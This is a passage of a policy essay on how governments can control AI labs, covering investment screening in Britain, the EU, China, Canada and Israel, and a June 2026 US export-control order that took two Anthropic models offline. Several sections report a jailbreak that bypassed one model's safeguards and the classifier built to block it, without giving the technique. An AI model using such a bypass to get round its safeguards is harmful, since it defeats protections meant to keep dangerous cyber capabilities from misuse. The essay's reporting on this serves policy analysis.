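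A sale of Tamarack in California could therefore need UK government approval if its British office develops AI. The government's consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), sets out a plan to narrow the AI category to companies that create or modify AI systems. The change would remove most companies that only use AI from the category, but it would not remove any frontier lab.

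The Act gives ministers an unusual power to review transfers of assets, including "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. Its examples include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. It does not name model weights, but they seem to fit the definition. The power covers licences to use an asset as well as outright purchases. The asset must be connected with activities in Britain or with supplies to people there, but it can be stored elsewhere. Hiring a researcher is probably outside this power, since the new employer gains her knowledge without acquiring any right from the old one.

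An order can include any condition the minister reasonably considers necessary and proportionate, such as a supervisor inside the company or a ban on revealing the order's contents. It can govern conduct abroad by British nationals and residents, British companies and any foreign company doing business in Britain. The government must publish notice of a final order but can leave out details that are commercially sensitive or bear on national security.

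### The European Union, China, Canada and Israel

The EU leaves the decision on each investment to its member states. All 27 now have screening systems, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026); Cyprus introduced the last in April 2026. The 2019 regulation let governments and the European Commission comment on one another's cases but did not oblige any state to screen. Paul, Weiss's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) describes its replacement, which applies from 17 January 2028. Every state will have to require advance authorisation for foreign investment in several fields, including AI, and may keep stricter rules. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) reports that the new regulation also covers investments that foreigners make through EU subsidiaries. If an American company bid for the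 French lab Mistral, other governments could object, but the French government would decide.

China's security review measures date from 2021. Zhou explains that a foreign investor must file before any investment in a defence-related field, and before gaining actual control of a company in fields such as key technologies and internet services. An investor with less than half the shares can have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, personnel, finances or technology. The authorities can also call in a deal for review if nobody filed it.

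Chinese officials have wide discretion because the Foreign Investment Law makes their decisions final. The April 2026 order that reversed Meta's purchase of Manus was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). O'Melveny adds that export and data rules would not have allowed officials to reverse the sale, and that a competition review would have required evidence and a published decision.

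The Investment Canada Act lets the Canadian government review almost any foreign investment, including minority stakes and new businesses, on national-security grounds. The government's guidelines list AI as a sensitive technology. Amendments passed in March 2024 provide for filing before a deal closes in sectors specified by regulation. They also let ministers impose interim conditions during a review, which could stop a buyer from copying a lab's research before officials decide.

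Israel has no general law for screening foreign investment. Since 2020 a committee led by the Finance Ministry has advised regulators on foreign investments that already need a regulator's approval, as in banking or telecommunications. Investments in AI companies usually need no such approval, so foreigners can often buy one without any review. Israel has more leverage over companies that took research grants from its Innovation Authority. They need the authority's consent to move the resulting know-how abroad, and the fee can reach six times the grant.

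| System | What officials can review | When parties must file | Timetable | Completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, inward | Foreign control of a US business; some minority stakes in sensitive companies | Certain government-backed stakes and critical-technology deals | 30 days for a short filing; 45 + 45 days for a full one, plus 15 for the president | Open to review at any time unless cleared; forced sale possible |
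| United States, outward | American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI | Within 30 days after a notifiable deal; other deals banned | No ordinary approval stage | Forced sale possible if the deal was banned |
| United Kingdom | Control of companies or assets; material influence over companies | Before passing 25, 50 or 75 percent in 17 fields | 30 working days, then 30 + 45 if called in | Six months after ministers learn of the deal, normally within five years |
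| European Union, from 2028 | Set by each state, but must include AI | Before investing in the listed fields | Set by each state within common limits | At least 15 months; up to five years in some states |
| China | Direct or indirect investment that may affect national security | Defence-related investments; control in other important fields | 15 + 30 + 60 business days, extendable | Can be called in and unwound |
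| Canada | Almost any foreign investment | New businesses and acquisitions of control; before closing in sectors set by regulation | Up to about 200 days | Generally up to five years if nobody filed |
| Israel | Deals that already need a regulator's approval | No general duty | Depends on the regulator | No general power to unwind |

The European figures for completed deals come from Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026). A case can take longer than the number of days in the table. In Britain the clock stops while a company answers a formal demand for information, and the minister and the buyer can agree to extend the deadline. Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *It's that time of the year again*, found that officials took an average of 11 working days just to accept a mandatory filing as complete, up from seven a year earlier.

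### DeepMind and the Manchester licence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The British government had few means of stopping the sale. Ministers could intervene in mergers on national-security grounds, but in most cases only if the target had a British turnover above £70 million or the merger gave the parties a quarter of a market. DeepMind had little revenue, and *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is also why the American, European and British competition authorities did not examine the sale.

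Politicians also showed little interest in the sale of DeepMind. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) records a mention in a general House of Lords debate on research, months after the deal closed. In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the government's AI Safety Institute, asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale and whether it could still buy the company back.

Ministers cannot use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to undo Google's purchase of DeepMind, because the Act covers only transactions from 12 November 2020 onwards. If Google's parent company, Alphabet, now sold DeepMind, the buyer would need approval. Ministers could also call in for review a licence that gave another company DeepMind's source code. Even a transfer of DeepMind's shares between two Alphabet companies might need approval. Cripps' *Why that group restructuring might not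 be as straightforward as you think* notes that internal reorganisations are still in scope. The government plans to exempt some of them.

The LessWrong post also calls for a review of Google's 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its own research group. The Act would apply only if the merger transferred shares or gave some part of Google new rights over DeepMind's assets. Ministers would also have had to act within six months of learning of the merger, which Google announced publicly.

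An order has to address a risk that arises from the new transaction, so a minister would struggle to justify separating DeepMind from Google over a small share transfer. A genuine sale of DeepMind would give the government more scope to intervene. According to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary by Dan Spacie, ministers in 2025 required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to keep manufacturing in Britain and supplying from there. They could perhaps impose a similar condition to keep DeepMind's research in London. But the Act gives them no general right to a copy of DeepMind's weights and no power to stop its researchers from resigning.

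On 20 July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, used the power over assets to block a licence agreement between the University of Manchester and Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, the first prohibition under the Act. The licence would have let the company develop, make and sell products using the technology in two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022). Chad Bray reported in the South China Morning Post that the stated reason was that the technology could help build defence or technological capabilities, and that the risk would arise once the Chinese company had the intellectual property.

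The parties had no duty to notify the government of the licence, because it transferred an asset and not a company. Still, Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) reports that the government received a voluntary notification. A lab that wanted to license its training methods to a foreign partner would also have to choose between reporting the deal and risking a later call-in.

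The case did not involve a frontier model. Later orders on know-how have also covered non-Chinese buyers. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026) records that in August 2026 ministers made a final order on the transfer of chipmaking patents and know-how from the University of Birmingham to Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company.

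### China's intelligence and state secrets laws

Unlike investment screening, a law that compels assistance can apply without a transaction. Western governments most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 as an example. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help.

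US officials have often read Article 7 broadly, as creating a duty for every Chinese company and citizen. The article neither mentions nor excludes weights or research. It also has no geographical limit, so on this reading the duty would still apply to a Chinese researcher in California. Supporters of this reading add that the phrase "in accordance with the law" offers little protection where the courts answer to the ruling party.

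Defenders of a narrower reading see Article 7 as a statement of principle because it appears among the law's general provisions. They argue that an agency needs a specific legal power before it can demand anything. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. The law also punishes obstruction and leaks but sets no separate penalty for declining to help, which leaves room to argue that cooperation is not compulsory. Huawei, which had an obvious interest in the question, commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun in 2018. The opinion argued that the law did not oblige Huawei to plant spying tools in its equipment and did not apply to its foreign subsidiaries.

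Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Donald Clarke of George Washington University argue that the dispute over the statute's wording has limited practical importance, because a Chinese company's ability to refuse a request depends more on political power than on the statute. Their argument is persuasive for a lab in Beijing, which would find it hard to resist a serious demand on either reading. The wording matters more for a researcher abroad. Even if she has a legal duty, Chinese officials cannot readily enforce it in California, though they may be able to pressure her if she returns or has family in China. The statute's text is not evidence that any particular person has received a request or would comply with one.

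The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, applies more directly to research and staff. It covers secrets in science and technology, but a private lab's research, however valuable, becomes a state secret only if an authority classifies it or the lab takes on classified work. Employees in classified posts need approval to travel abroad, and the law restricts their travel and new jobs for a set period after they leave. The 2024 revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not classified but could cause harm if it leaked.

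Under both laws, a lab may commit an offence by disclosing a secret demand. There is no public record of an order to an AI lab under either law. China's reported limits on AI researchers' travel resemble the rules for staff who handle classified information, but this does not show which law officials used.

### British technical capability notices

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can give a communications company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the means to carry out surveillance warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the government needs a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data.

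The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough that it could include a lab whose chatbot stores conversations with people in Britain. A notice to such a lab would mainly concern users' messages. The power does not seem suited to obtaining weights or training methods, and it does not control where researchers work.

A company that receives a notice may not reveal it without the government's permission. According to press reports, Apple received one in January 2025 that demanded access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users the next month but could not publicly confirm the notice. In April, the tribunal that hears such cases refused the government's request to keep even the basic details of Apple's legal challenge secret. No notice to an AI lab is publicly known, but a lab that received one would have to keep it secret, so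 this is only weak evidence that none exists.

### American secrecy orders and the Defense Production Act

Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency decides that publishing an invention in a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep it secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. More than 6,000 orders were in force in 2023. The applicant can claim compensation. An inventor who violates an order by disclosing the invention can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison.

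This law could apply to a training method or chip design that a lab tried to patent. It does not cover weights or methods that the lab keeps as trade secrets, and it restricts staff only as holders of the secret invention. Frontier labs therefore avoid most of its effect when they choose secrecy over patents for commercial reasons.

The statute forbids disclosing the invention, but inventors have sometimes publicised the order itself. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering an encryption device. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. The published totals of orders do not identify the applicants, and no order against a frontier lab is publicly known.

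The Defense Production Act is broader, although Congress must periodically renew most of it. It lets the president require a company to accept government contracts needed for national defence and to fulfil them before other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A separate power lets the government demand information from industry.

Under the Commerce Department's rules on priority orders, a supplier may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has never sold. A lab that sells access to a hosted model would find it hard to refuse the government the same access. It would have a better argument against handing over weights it has never sold, or a model it uses only internally.

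The government might describe an order to retrain a model or remove its safeguards as a demand for a service the lab already performs for customers, while the lab might answer that it has never sold such a product. The allocation power may be wider, but courts have not tested it on this kind of software. The act does not oblige individual researchers to stay in their jobs.

The government has already used the information power on AI labs. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, their safety test results, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. The order did not require developers to hand over the weights. The White House announced in January 2024 that it was using the Defense Production Act to compel these reports. Critics objected that Congress had not written the Act for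 general oversight of AI, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before a court had settled the question.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a contract dispute, and Anthropic disclosed the threat. The act has no general gag rule, so an American lab can usually resist such a demand by making it public, unless classification or a contract prevents disclosure. A company under a British notice doesn't have that option.

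### Unused powers and decisions made in advance

British officials received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). They called in 60 transactions, imposed conditions on eight and blocked one. These figures may understate the screening power's influence because they include only deals that the parties still wanted to pursue after considering the law.

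Voluntary filings are one sign that parties anticipate government scrutiny. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 147 voluntary filings and 1,135 mandatory ones. Some of the parties that filed voluntarily may have wanted certainty for a lender. Others may have feared a later call-in, and they had some reason to. Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* (2026) reports that officials found and called in six deals that nobody had notified.

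Fear of punishment is harder to establish as a reason companies comply. Mitchell and colleagues report 42 potential offences of completing a deal without approval, none of which led to a penalty. Companies may still comply because an unapproved deal is void, which could be worse for a buyer than a fine.

Deterrence is difficult to infer from the same data because they leave out investors who stayed away. Chinese investors accounted for 2 percent of accepted notifications but 30 percent of call-ins. Perhaps many others did not come forward because they expected a refusal, or perhaps few wanted to invest in these fields in the first place. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) calls the process a "black box" because the government does not publish its non-final decisions.

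American reports give a little more information about deals that failed before a formal decision. In 2023 the president blocked no transactions reviewed by CFIUS, but parties to nine transactions withdrew their filings and abandoned the deals after CFIUS found no adequate safeguard or the parties rejected the ones it proposed. A count of presidential orders would leave out all nine. Deals dropped before filing don't appear in the CFIUS report either.

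For AI companies, most of the evidence so far consists of lawyers' predictions. The law firm O'Melveny expects the Manus order to discourage foreign purchases of companies with Chinese origins, and suggests that some buyers approach Chinese officials before closing. Firms that sell regulatory advice have an interest in that conclusion, though it may well be correct. Testing it would require records of abandoned negotiations, or a comparison of how similar companies raised money before and after the order. Filings would not capture founders who accept only domestic investors from the start to avoid a later review.

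## The United States order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

The order that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 is much better documented than the deals investors drop because they fear a review. Reporters saw three letters, the company published two accounts, and an official later answered questions in Congress. The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

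### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations it trusts to use the model for defence.

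Security agencies were uneasy before the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, recounts that Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get a previous Mythos model. After the administration approved the list, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

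The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

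A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access without a licence, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

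Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, in a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed blocked.

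On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

### The legal grounds

The first letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model anywhere in the world, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but gave no reason for the restriction and no end date.

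Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions he cited. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations applies the "is informed" power to items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

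The second provision fits the order poorly because it concerns military intelligence in named countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including a student in Toronto. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable. Commerce could reply that only a general ban would work, since a spy can pose as a student in Toronto. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that Commerce would then have to show that Anthropic's existing safeguards could not contain the danger.

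The first provision raises a procedural problem. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, partly answered the question at a hearing in July. S&P Global reported that he testified there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. Even if he is right about the "is informed" power, that doesn't show that Commerce could skip the steps in section 4817.

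Lutnick also assumed that using a hosted model counts as receiving an export, contrary to the bureau's 2009 opinion on cloud computing. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau gave similar advice in 2011 and 2014, and that all three opinions are still on its website. In January 2026, the House again passed the bill on remote access.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce may base its defence on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to it might be a slow way of releasing it. The essay treats this argument as weak because the deemed-export rule excludes a program's object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. In 2016 the bureau also explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

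Lawyers were more critical of the order after its text became public. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. On 18 June, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown noted that the legal definition of "technology" requires the models to be necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and that Lutnick never identified one. He also did not cite classification 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights.

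### Why Americans lost the models too

The order still allowed an American citizen in California to use Fable 5. Anthropic switched the model off for that person too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

To apply the order, Anthropic would have needed to know where each user was and what passport or residence permit each one held. A French engineer in Boston was a foreign person under the rules unless the engineer had a green card. The ban on foreign persons did not cover an American on holiday in Paris, but the ban on sending the models abroad probably did.

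Business customers made this even harder. Many companies connect a model to their own software, so requests from hundreds of employees reach the lab through one account. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that a foreign employee might be using a controlled model indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool, without anyone having decided to grant access. Because penalties applied to each violation, a lab that guessed at its users' nationality would have taken a large risk.

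Anthropic's explanation is convincing for the first night but less complete for the rest of the 18 days, when the company might have reopened the models to customers willing to certify that only Americans would use them. The partial return on 26 June did not require checking each user's nationality, because Lutnick approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

The order also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the company's newest models. Rozenshtein observed that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick restored the researchers' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, which suggests that officials also came to see some drawback in excluding them.

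### The government's account and the company's

Most of the officials' version comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters and from David Sacks, a White House adviser and former White House AI chief, who posted on X the day after the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects much of it. Anthropic gave its side that Friday night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and again on 30 June, and a source close to the company added details.

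| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The concern | A bypass that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon | A narrow bypass that revealed minor flaws, which other public models could also find |
| Chinese access | Unnamed sources reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass | Officials never raised it with the company |
| Notice | Hours of talks on Friday, with the letter as a last resort | A phone call with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
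| Refusal | Chief executive Dario Amodei would neither fix the model nor withdraw it | The finding did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users |

Anthropic has produced more evidence than officials have about how dangerous the bypass was. It reported that several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Neither source is neutral, since Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report. But officials have offered no comparable detail to support the more serious account, and Semafor, which reported the suspicion about a Chinese-linked group, could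 not establish what the suspicion was based on.

Officials still had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and it presented Fable 5's safeguards as the reason the public could use one, so any flaw in those safeguards was bound to attract attention. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), thought that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe that description.

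Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When a member asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials thought even very strong safeguards were inadequate for such a capable model. Lutnick's letter contained no assessment that would show whether they thought so.

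The two sides disagree less about notice than they seem to. Even on the government's account, about a day passed between Jassy's first conversation with the White House and Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, a source close to the company told Axios, and the government did not object. The company had already learned of the bypass from Amazon, so only the threat of a legal order was a surprise.

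Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw the models when officials asked, because both were still running when the 90 minutes ended. Whether it refused to repair Fable 5 is much less clear. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no lab can build at present. By the end of June Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also wrongly blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Lutnick lifted the controls although Anthropic still said that perfect resistance was probably impossible, so the government seems to have accepted less than it first demanded.

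The letter of 12 June is good evidence of what Commerce ordered, the powers it claimed and the penalties it threatened, but not of its motive, because Lutnick gave none. The claims about the bypass, the refusal and the "last resort" all come from what officials said afterwards, mostly on social media or anonymously, as do their denials. Sacks denied any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

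### What Anthropic agreed to

People familiar with the negotiations told Bloomberg that Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick's letter of 30 June, addressed to Brown, tied the end of the controls to three commitments. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which cites a copy seen by Reuters, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them before others found them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the controls back if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

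Anthropic published a longer list the same day:

- Before it broadly releases a model that advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, it will give selected government bodies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
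- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

The government had some of this before the order. Anthropic had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years, and it described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Neither list obliges Anthropic to hand over model weights or unpublished training methods, or to let the government veto releases.

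Before June, Anthropic could have ended its testing arrangement and risked only bad relations. Since 30 June, Commerce has had a stated ground for taking the models offline again if Anthropic breaches its undertakings. The promise about future models matters most because it extends a dispute over one bypass to products that Anthropic had not yet built.

### The unpublished framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary arrangement for early government access to new models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a system without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Commerce's "is informed" letter then had much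 the same effect as a mandatory system, but only for one company.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the framework, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They were also to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a threshold on this test becomes a "covered frontier model". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

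The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers and whether it stops labs from sharing them with other governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. If the framework bars such sharing, Washington could decide whether an ally can examine a model before the ally's hospitals and banks start using it.

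The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. An exemption would spare developers who cannot control who uses their models, but it would also let a lab avoid review by releasing a model's weights openly, the only kind of release that no later order can undo. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* suggests that officials could keep the cyber tests classified but publish a rough measure of capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them.

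The government was already influencing releases before the framework existed. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the government and, at the government's request, released them only to a small group of partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became available again to approved organisations. OpenAI did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), but called it the best route to a wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite optimal.

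In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was now deciding who got early access to new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this affected Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, and that the labs had previously chosen their own partners. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The change may have been smaller than the report implies, since Anthropic had submitted its list of 111 organisations for approval well before the June order.

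An official had told Axios in June that any future model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. That is hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework, unless officials believe, as Kessler hinted in July, that a lab can decline the review but Commerce can then send it a letter.

### Emil Michael and the Super Intelligence Force

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described the threat more openly in an October interview with The Information, reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). A White House official had already named export controls as a possible way to pressure AI companies that did not cooperate. Michael agreed in the interview that such controls were a suitable means of disciplining labs. As precedents, he cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners'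 use of certain technologies, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

Michael cited Anthropic as his example. He said the company refused to pull back a model after the government learned of a jailbreak, and that within two hours it was under export controls. His account leaves out the dispute over how serious the jailbreak was.

Michael's remarks carry weight because he is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that had held its first full meeting the day before the interview. His role there covers the government's relationship with the labs and how they report incidents. A lab that has to report a safety failure to the task force will therefore be reporting to an official who has publicly endorsed export controls as a means of discipline. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress had warned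 in June, as Nolan reported, that the order might make labs less open with the government about their models.

The interview may also help a future challenger in court. The provisions Lutnick cited exist to protect essential technology and keep it from hostile intelligence services, and a general wish to keep companies in line fits neither purpose. A judge might still defer to the government on national security, particularly if officials could show a real risk in this case.

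### What one case can prove

The case shows that the government can act fast. Little more than four hours passed between the phone call that Anthropic described and the binding order, whereas a full CFIUS review takes at least several weeks. Commerce did not need to hold a hearing, publish a rule or get another department's agreement. Previous "is informed" letters were also fast, but none had cut off the general public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they usually concerned sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers.

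The episode also shows that a weak legal basis need not matter much in the short run. The one known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's powers. The controls were lifted a week later, and no ruling in the case is publicly known. The government can now argue that there is nothing left for a court to decide, and Legion can answer that Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic chose to negotiate. It had recently filed to go public at a valuation of close to a trillion dollars, and a court fight would have kept its best products offline for longer.

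The concessions are weaker evidence of leverage, because Anthropic was already cooperating with federal testers. Days before the order, Amodei had also published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic would probably have made some of the June commitments anyway. The timing and the government's reserved power to reimpose the controls suggest that the order produced the rest, but only the company's internal papers could show which ones.

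OpenAI's behaviour may be the better sign of leverage. Two weeks after the order took Anthropic's newest models offline, OpenAI accepted a limited release that it openly disliked, even though it is not publicly known to have received a letter like Anthropic's. But OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It wanted to help design the review process, and a staged release has some merit for a model with strong cyber abilities, as Anthropic had shown by starting with Glasswing.

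Anthropic was also unusually exposed because it is an American company, its models run on servers it can switch off, it was on bad terms with the administration, and it had a share sale to protect. If it had published Fable 5's weights, the same letter could not have recalled them. A lab based in Paris would have been harder to threaten, although American chips and cloud companies would have given Commerce some leverage over it.

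The government had reasons to settle as well. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work. Allied governments and companies had lost the same tools. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A government can more easily threaten a ban this damaging to its own interests than keep it in force, and it is unclear from the 18 days in June how long the administration would have held out if Anthropic had refused to negotiate.

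## China's reversal of the Manus sale and its travel limits on AI researchers

Six weeks before Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models, Beijing ordered Meta to reverse its completed purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore the previous summer. According to O'Melveny, China had never used its investment review rules to undo a completed deal. Officials also kept Manus's founders in China during the review and reportedly limit foreign travel by AI staff at several private firms.

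### From China to Singapore to Meta

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the parent company of Manus, in 2022, with operations in Wuhan and Beijing. In March 2025 the company launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out long tasks on a virtual computer. In the launch demonstration, the agent opened a file of job applications, scored the candidates and wrote up a ranking (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*). Chinese state media hailed the company as the next DeepSeek.

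Manus ran on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and was not a frontier lab. Its own contribution was the software that plans a task, chooses tools and keeps track of earlier steps. A buyer would get code, know-how, customers and staff, but not the weights of a leading model.

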